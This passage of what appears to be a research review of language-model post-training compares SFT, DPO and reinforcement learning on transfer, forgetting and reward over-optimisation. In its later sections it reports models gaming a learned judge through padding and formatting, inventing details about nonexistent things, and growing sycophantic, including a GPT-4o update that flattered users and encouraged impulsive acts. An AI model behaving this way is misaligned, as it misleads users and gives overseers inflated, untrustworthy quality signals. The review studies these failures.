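| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Programming, stricter tests (HumanEval+) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
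| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average by about two points, and nearly all of that came from AlpacaEval 2. Without that test, the average would have risen only from 82.7 to 82.9. Scores rose by 2.6 points in following precise instructions, by 2.2 in general knowledge, and by smaller amounts in reasoning, school mathematics and programming. Together, these gains exceeded the losses of 3.5 points in competition mathematics and 2.2 in safety.

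The 19-point gain in chat may not mean that people prefer the answers, because GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2. In the recipe for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, GPT-4o also scored the answers that went into the preference pairs, so some of the gain may come from a better fit to what closely related models score highly. The AlpacaEval 2 score adjusts for length, so longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

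The preference stage apparently does not need strong answers. Geng and colleagues repeated it for the 8-billion-parameter model with chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge. The resulting model matched the original Tülu model on a set of 11 tests. This method also avoided about $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling and cut the computation for generating the data to about 6 per cent of the original.

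*Olmo 3* (2025) adopted this approach for its preference stage, between SFT and reinforcement learning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on about 200,000 such pairs. The chat model used about 260,000, including multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged.

Because the Olmo developers released the model from each training stage, other researchers can test which stage changed a given behaviour. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) did this for choices between risky options, where reasoning models and chat models behave differently. Neither DPO nor the later reinforcement learning systematically changed the Olmo models' choices, and SFT was the most likely source of the difference. This finding concerns behaviour rather than quality, but it is consistent with the evidence from the headings. Pairs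 that contrast generally better and worse answers contain little information about how to weigh risks.

### When SFT comes close

LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, is the best-known case of a purely supervised model performing comparably to one trained with RLHF, DaVinci003. But the two models had different pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. A preference stage might have improved LIMA further.

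Li's 2026 study of post-training algorithms avoids that problem by starting every method from the same model. At 1.5 billion parameters, plain SFT beat DPO. At 7 billion, SimPO beat SFT, but most of its lead came from how the models presented their final answers, and the lead almost disappeared under more lenient scoring.

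## Transfer to new tasks and loss of earlier skills

Most experiments on transfer to new tasks and forgetting use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of preferences. Some of the results should carry over to RLHF, which also trains a policy on its own answers and weights them by their advantage. Results that depend on an accurate reward may not carry over, because a reward model, unlike an arithmetic check, can give a persuasive wrong answer a high score. Results about training on a model's own answers may not apply to DPO, which often uses answers from other models.

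There is less evidence on training with a learned reward, and the results are less dramatic. In Kirk and colleagues' study, RLHF and SFT mostly lost about the same amount of performance when the prompts changed.

### A card game with new rules

The slogan that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through real city streets. Each task had a text version and an image version.

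During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt gave them the values 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The team also kept the rules and changed the images, training on black suits and testing on red ones, or training on routes in New York and testing on routes in other cities.

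| Test | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

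Both methods started from the "before" model, which had already been through some SFT. For the changed rules, the two methods used equal amounts of computation.

With new card values, most of the gap comes from the decline after SFT. Reinforcement learning added only 3 or 3.5 points, and the model still failed about 85 per cent of the games. The gain also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer using the feedback a checking program gave after each attempt. In a separate comparison on the text game, reinforcement learning improved the score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts and by 0.5 with one. Much of what transferred may therefore have been skill at using feedback.

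"Memorizes" is also an imprecise description of the result. Chu and colleagues tested whether a model applies a rule it hasn't trained on, and a model can fail those tests without being able to recite any of its training examples.

The same paper contains a strong argument for SFT. When the team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the software couldn't extract a result, so there was no useful reward to learn from. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rule when the starting model had been fine-tuned too heavily, and the model kept applying the old rule.

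### Prompts that never change

In the card game's training data, the sentence that states the card values was always the same. A model that ignored this sentence and always counted a king as 10 would therefore have the same loss as one that used it. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that this explains much of the failure.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT, Qwen solved 98 per cent of Sokoban puzzles. When the prompt renamed the moves, so that 1 meant up and 2 meant down, it solved none. They then ran a test in which the prompt gave the new names but only the old ones worked. Qwen scored 93 per cent, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

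Varying the training prompts raised Qwen's success with unfamiliar move names from zero to between 84 and 92 per cent. In each training example, random words replaced the names of the moves, and the prompt stated what each word meant.

The card game was harder to fix. The table gives Llama's success rates in per cent. The last column shows results on the deceptive test, in which the model is told a new rule but scored by the old one.

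| Training | Old rule | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Deceptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 0 |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the rule but hardly helped with the values 11, 12 and 13, the change Chu and colleagues had tested. That change also requires arithmetic with numbers that were not in the training games. The model handled the change only after training on demonstrations that included the reasoning as well as the answer.

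The source of those demonstrations weakens the rebuttal somewhat. The team trained Qwen3-8B on each task with reinforcement learning, had it generate the demonstrations, and kept only the correct ones. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on a general method, but reinforcement learning helped to produce that method. The comparison with reinforcement learning in Sokoban is also weak for Llama, which solved only 43 per cent of puzzles of the type it was trained on after reinforcement learning.

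Reinforcement learning probably copes better with unvaried prompts because of the model it starts from. The reward is as ambiguous as the SFT loss, since a model that always counts a king as 10 still gets the maximum reward. But if the model already uses the rule in the prompt to find correct answers, the reward reinforces both the answers and the use of the rule. This would also explain why reinforcement learning couldn't rescue the heavily fine-tuned model. Once a model no longer uses the rule, no training game gives it a higher reward for using it again.

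### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on several answers to each question, while an SFT dataset often has only one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and measured its average score on 12 tests in other areas, including science, planning and common sense.

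Reinforcement learning with eight answers per question raised that average from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, the team took answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning, from the larger Qwen3-14B, or from a mixture of both. They first used one correct answer per question, then about 138,000 answers to match the number used in reinforcement learning.

| Share of answers from the reinforcement-trained model (%) | One answer per question | About 138,000 answers |
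|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 70 | 40.1 | 42.9 |
| 50 | 35.4 | 41.3 |
| 10 | 36.7 | not tested |
| 0 | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With matched data, the best SFT run scored 0.6 points higher than reinforcement learning. That gap is about one standard error, without counting the variation between training runs, which the team didn't measure. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5. SFT matched reinforcement learning in both cases, but the differences are too small to show that it did better.

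The source of the answers mattered at least as much as their number. SFT on 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B alone recovered less than a third of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In the best mixture for Qwen2.5-7B, 90% of the answers came from the reinforcement-trained model, and in the best mixture for Qwen3-8B-Base, half did. SFT was therefore partly copying what reinforcement learning had already found, and a developer would have to run reinforcement learning first to get those answers.

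Of the 138,264 answers, 98,641 were wrong. Adding them still improved general reasoning, perhaps because a solution with a wrong result can contain many sound steps. Kopiczko and colleagues saw a similar effect with wrong solutions to hard problems, but repetition helped more in their study than in Hou and colleagues' work. When Hou and colleagues trained for three passes on the 39,623 correct answers, the model did worse outside mathematics than after one pass through the full set, which takes only slightly more computation.

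The researchers attribute the higher average to the variety of solution methods. A language model sorted the methods in the answers into 138 kinds, and larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. When the researchers removed rare methods from the training data, the model used them in 40 correct answers on one broad knowledge test, compared with 108 before. This shows that SFT passes on rare methods, but not how much they contribute to the higher average.

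The average across the 12 tests should be interpreted cautiously because it includes MMLU-Pro, where the model trained with SFT probably failed to give its choices in a form that the scoring software could read. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should score about 10 per cent, but the model scored 1.1 per cent after SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7 per cent.

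Without MMLU-Pro and the closely related MMLU-Pro+, the untrained model averages 37.5 on the remaining ten tests and the reinforcement-trained model averages 44.7. SFT with one answer per question averages 41.7 when trained on Qwen3-14B's answers and 44.5 when trained on the 70 per cent mixture. Most of SFT's apparent disadvantage in the one-answer comparison therefore comes from those two tests, and some of it may reflect how models present an answer rather than how they reason.

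### Examples beyond the model's reach

SFT also trains on every example, however hard. In GRPO, a question has no effect when all the sampled answers are wrong, because their advantages are zero. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that reinforcement learning generalises better partly because it skips such questions.

One study tested how the difficulty of training examples affects transfer, using SFT alone on models that handle images and text. The model answered each training example eight times. An example counted as hard if all eight answers were wrong and medium if some were right. Separate training runs then used equal numbers of hard and medium examples. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained to name objects in photographs, its accuracy on new photographs was almost the same with hard examples (85.3 per cent) as with medium ones (85.5 per cent).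 On artistic pictures of objects, its accuracy fell from 57.3 to 43.3 per cent after training on hard examples and rose to 58.7 per cent after training on medium ones.

The effect was much smaller when the task was to locate an object in an image. Even so, Lu and colleagues report that SFT without the hard examples generalised better than reinforcement learning. Gekhman and colleagues found similar harm from training on unknown facts.

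### Training on one narrow task

SFT did clearly worse in a comparison by Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, which trained models to predict their own behaviour. The training task was to estimate how likely a given edit to a prompt was to change the model's answer. The test had nine kinds of question, such as how likely the model was to answer correctly, or which part of a prompt affected its output most. A score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, and the maximum is 1.

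| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | +0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.070 | +0.129 |

Both models performed worse after SFT than before training, but better after reinforcement learning. SFT did teach the training task, though. On held-out examples of the same kind, Llama was at least as good after SFT as after reinforcement learning at distinguishing edits that changed its answer from edits that didn't.

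When Zeng and colleagues looked at Llama's answers to the other kinds of question, they found gibberish, which scored 0. SFT had trained the model on one answer format, and it could no longer produce the others. The team also tried six versions of the demonstrations on Qwen, and all six lowered its overall score.

Reinforcement learning also had an advantage here, because its reward included a bonus for answers in the required format. In a related experiment that used reinforcement learning on all the question types, the team estimated how much of the improvement came from better predictions rather than more readable answers. Better predictions accounted for 88 per cent of the improvement in Qwen but only 45 per cent in Llama. The comparison is good evidence that narrow SFT can damage a model, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught Llama much about itself.

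### Forgetting and distance from the start

Losing the ability to answer in other formats is a form of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under the two methods. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

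A method can appear to forget less only because it has learned less. The team therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best old-task performance at the same level of new-task performance. As performance on the new task improved, old-task performance stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

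The mathematics result may overstate the difference. The demonstrations were answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. SFT lasted only one or two epochs, which may have been too short to get past the early dip that Ren and colleagues found, though their smallest model never fully recovered from it.

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task in which a small network is shown a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct answer, while SFT trained the network on arbitrarily chosen correct answers, such as 0 for every even digit. The network's earlier skill was recognising pictures of clothing.

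The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well. In the toy task, a single curve fitted the results of both methods and accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71 per cent. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in the toy task.

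The team then worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another check, SFT on the output of a reinforcement-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning. Both results suggest that the answers a model learns to give matter more than the training algorithm.

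### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

The title of the paper refers to a tendency of reinforcement learning to find, among all the policies that solve a task, one near the starting model. For a reward of 1 or 0, the argument is short. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $q$ any policy that gives only correct answers. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\ln \pi_0(\text{correct}).$$

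Here $\pi_0(\text{correct})$ is the starting model's chance of being right, which doesn't depend on $q$. The other term on the right is zero only when $q$ gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the starting model did. The nearest perfect policy therefore drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

Suppose a model gives correct answer X 40 per cent of the time, correct answer Y 10 per cent and wrong answers the other 50. The closest policy that is always correct gives X 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent, with a divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If every demonstration uses Y, SFT that fits them perfectly produces a policy that always gives Y, with a divergence of 2.30. This policy is also always correct, but its divergence from the original model is more than three times as large.

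Reinforcement learning tends towards the first policy because it samples X and Y in the proportions the model already gives them and rewards them equally. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it reaches the nearest perfect policy under certain conditions, but acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet them. Their proof also uses the divergence with the trained policy first, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence with the starting model first. In the toy task, the two divergences accounted for 93 and 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, respectively, so the difference may not matter much.

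The argument weakens when the reward comes from preferences. In the running example, a check that only tests accuracy would remove answer C, which contains an invented fact, and leave A and B in their old proportions, at a divergence of 0.22 from the SFT policy. A reward model that also scores A above B would train the policy to give A every time, raising the divergence to 0.69. RLHF therefore relies partly on the KL penalty to limit divergence, while a simple pass-or-fail reward limits it without a penalty.

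Shenfeld and colleagues also tested a preference loss, a version of SimPO, on chemistry questions, with correct answers as chosen and another model's wrong answers as rejected. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning that used only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who found the same advantage for reinforcement learning but credited it to negative examples. SimPO has no reference model, so the SimPO result may not hold for DPO, but it does show that training on comparisons isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

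Later work has partly supported the explanation. According to Hou and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data. Lin and colleagues tested whether SFT generalises better when the model stays near its starting point, by adding a penalty for moving away. The penalty helped, but less than varied prompts did, and it could slightly reduce performance on harder puzzles. Staying close to the starting model seems to help more with keeping old skills than with gaining new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they can't yet explain how a shift on one task disrupts another, and they haven't tested the largest models.

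### Which conditions decide the outcome

The effect of SFT plausibly depends more on how far the demonstrations are from the model's own answers than on whether they are correct. This would explain why hard examples damaged Lu and colleagues' models even though the labels were correct, while nearly 100,000 wrong answers helped Hou and colleagues' model. The labels on Lu and colleagues' hard examples were answers that the model hadn't given once in eight attempts. Most of the wrong answers in Hou and colleagues' best dataset resembled what the model would write anyway, because they came from a descendant of it.

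Distance can't be the whole explanation, because a model sometimes has to learn an answer it would almost never give. A small distance also doesn't help if every training prompt states the same rule, as the card game showed. The practical advice for developers using SFT is to vary whatever the model needs to read, include the reasoning, and use answers close to the model's own where good ones exist. Finding good ones takes the most work, and the most successful SFT experiments here used answers already found through reinforcement learning.

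Whether reinforcement learning can do this depends on the starting model. Chu and colleagues needed SFT first because their base model didn't produce readable answers, and Lin and colleagues used ten steps of SFT for a similar reason. Zeng and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions. SFT on a narrow task harmed these models, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed the harm in Qwen and didn't reverse it in Llama. A short stage of SFT is useful for getting a model to earn some reward, but further SFT on narrow data can remove abilities that training on the reward can't restore.

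## How preference optimisation overfits its own signal

Preference optimisation replaces the errors in the demonstrations with errors in the reward learned from preferences. SFT reproduces a demonstrator's error about as often as it occurs in the data, but preference optimisation increases the frequency of answers that the learned reward scores too highly, so an error can become far more common than it was originally.

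### A judge that overrates padding

In the running example, the true rewards are 2 for answer A (accurate and concise), 1 for B (accurate but padded) and −1 for C (with an invented fact). Suppose the judge mistakes padding for thoroughness and gives B a score of 3, but scores A and C correctly. The table shows the ideal policy under this judge.

| $\beta$ | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Judge's average score | True average reward |
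|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 48.1 | 47.6 | 4.3 | 2.35 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 37.7 | 61.5 | 0.8 | 2.59 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | 81.6 | under 0.1 | 2.82 | 1.18 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At $\beta=1$ the padded answer's share has doubled. The answers are still better on average than after SFT, because the judge correctly penalises the invented fact. But once C has almost gone, further optimisation mainly replaces A with B. The judge's score keeps rising while the true reward falls, eventually below the SFT model's. Over-optimisation means raising the judge's score past the point where real quality stops rising.

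A judge can seem reliable on the starting model's answers but still steer training towards a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common answers, which the judge ranks correctly, and a third that the model gives only 2 per cent of the time, which is the worst but gets the highest score. Because the third answer is rare, the judge's scores still tend to rise with quality on samples from the starting model. Strong optimisation then moves probability onto the third answer.

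### Reward models that overfit

A reward model can also overfit in the ordinary sense, by learning the quirks of its training labels. InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass over the data when OpenAI shuffled its overlapping comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues explain that when a labeler ranks nine answers, each one appears in eight pairs, so one pass trained the model on the same answer eight separate times. Keeping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting and made the model more accurate on held-out comparisons.

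Avoiding this kind of overfitting doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because a reward model that predicts labellers' choices perfectly also reproduces their biases.

### True quality against the judge's score

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of answers at many points in training, and human labels would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model in place of people. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On these labels they trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

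The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score $R$ well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the score peaked higher and at a larger $d$. With made-up values of $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing $b$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20.

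More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one did not change the gold score, while four times as much data raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of real quality on average, so average quality never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, but the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond it.

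This set-up leaves out labelling error, because the gold model's labels define quality. Human labels can differ from what the labeller really wants, and in practice a policy can exploit that difference as well.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder pattern in small Qwen and Llama policies trained against judges built on the same two models. Two much stronger reward models supplied the gold score. With an ordinary KL penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, while the judge's score kept climbing. By the end of training, 41 to 66 per cent of the rise in the judge's score was unsupported by the gold score. In one run, this share rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600.

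*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term over-optimisation only when true reward falls. By that definition, these runs barely over-optimised, though their later steps added almost nothing of value.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops widening the margin between two answers once that margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones.

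As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve. When $\beta$ allowed a lot of movement, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, got worse almost at once. The largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO, which aims for a fixed margin.

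A developer could easily miss the decline because, within each model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was a good predictor of the win rate.

Part of the reason is that preference pairs leave most answers unconstrained. Suppose the reference model gives answers X and Y equally often, and the data contain one label preferring X and one preferring Y. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives X and Y equally often. A policy that gives each answer 50 per cent of the time therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1 per cent of the time and an answer that appears nowhere in the data the other 98 per cent.

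### Length, formatting and invented details

Length is the best-documented bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27 per cent for a set of conversations and 53 per cent for technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the starting answers were already near the length limit.

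They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated judge preferred the resulting answers to the SFT model's 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary PPO. On the conversations, the win rates over the SFT model were 64 per cent with the length formula and 63 per cent with ordinary PPO.

The simulated judge may be biased towards long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers to each WebGPT question produced longer text than the length formula did, yet won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length with a KL penalty seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well as longer.

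The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 55.7 per cent of comparisons, but the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Length is easy to learn, and Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model had near-zero confidence on most other pairs. A weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model, and optimisation then strengthens it further.

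In Wang and colleagues' newer experiment, length was associated with between 14 and 30 per cent of the unsupported gain in the judge's score. The share associated with other biases depended on the judge. Removing the formatting from answers by a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen judge eliminated 35 per cent of the unsupported gain. With a Llama judge, formatting never accounted for more than 4 per cent.

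The choice of judge also determined how the policies handled facts. The team asked them 300 ordinary factual questions, and also asked about roughly 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Policy | Judge used in training | Factual questions correct | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
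|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (SFT only) | 41 | 10 | 83 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35 | 10 | 97 |
| Qwen | Llama | 21 | 67 | 17 |
| Llama | None (SFT only) | 35 | 21 | 95 |
| Llama | Qwen | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama | Llama | 2 | 98 | 30 |

Neither judge could check facts. The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident detail, so policies trained with it invented more details. Policies trained with the Llama judge explained how to look things up instead of answering, because that judge scored responses higher when they appeared diligent. The two judges were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, and a developer could not have predicted either result from that accuracy.

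### Agreeing with the user

Preference optimisation increases sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when the judge scores agreement above correction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition from the formula for the ideal policy. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores $\Delta$ more than every answer that corrects it, and the odds of agreement are multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\Delta=1$, a model that initially agrees 20 per cent of the time would agree 40 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 65 per cent at $\beta=0.5$.

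In one experiment, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggests something false. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

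OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was weak evidence of quality, because an update trained partly on approval would probably get it.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference optimisation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. These were the average rates across the three models, in per cent:

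| Behaviour | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference stage | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flattering or overly soft personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The large increases in flattery came with SFT. But the preference pairs for these models came mostly from AI judges or from pairing a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of training on users' ratings, the signal OpenAI suspected of increasing sycophancy.

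The results also depend on the kind of sycophancy tested. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model already shifted towards an answer that the prompt claimed was right, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor. But pretrained models mostly kept their answer when the user only objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models were the most likely to give way, but their simulated users also supplied reasons and citations, which may explain the difference.

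In Wang and colleagues' experiment, optimisation left sycophancy almost unchanged. Their judges gave about the same scores to answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion as to answers that did not, so training did not push the policy to follow such suggestions more or less often, as Shapira and colleagues' condition predicts.

### Where the variety goes

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike. Some of that follows from the objective, which is meant to remove bad answers. The objective doesn't require losing good alternatives, because two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at any $\beta$. But judges rarely score two good answers exactly the same, and a meaningless reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.1 at $\beta=1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$.

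Raters who favour familiar text cause a further loss. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus of $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is larger for answers that the reference model finds likely. The ideal policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Among equally good answers, this works like lowering the temperature. If the reference model uses one good wording 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, then with $\alpha=\beta$ the shares become 94 and 6 per cent. A weaker KL penalty should make the effect stronger, although Kirk and colleagues saw variety fall when the penalty was stronger.

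The formula doesn't show how large $\alpha$ is for real raters. For AI judges, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own writing partly because it is familiar to them. In their experiment, judges scored answers from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other judges did.

SFT narrows the output before preference optimisation begins. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations from a single other model picks up that model's habits, such as ChatGPT's frequent lists, and repeated epochs make it more likely to reproduce them. Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with an SFT model, so their figures don't count any variety already lost in SFT.

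### What the remedies achieve

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the running example, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 improves the true reward slightly, but the padded answer is still more common than after SFT. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warned this might depend on their settings. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, answers shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the new model won only 45 per cent of comparisons with the old one. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score fell noticeably after its peak only with an unusually weak penalty.

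An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and lowers the score when they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. One version uses the lowest score, and another subtracts a penalty for disagreement. If three reward models score the padded answer 3, 1 and 1, using the lowest score removes the error. The error remains if all three overrate padding, which is a risk because reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes.

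Fresh comparisons let the reward model learn from the policy's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score, so each doubling of the rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation and found that over-optimisation shrank, but rounds after the third helped little. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, though it left less room for optimisation.

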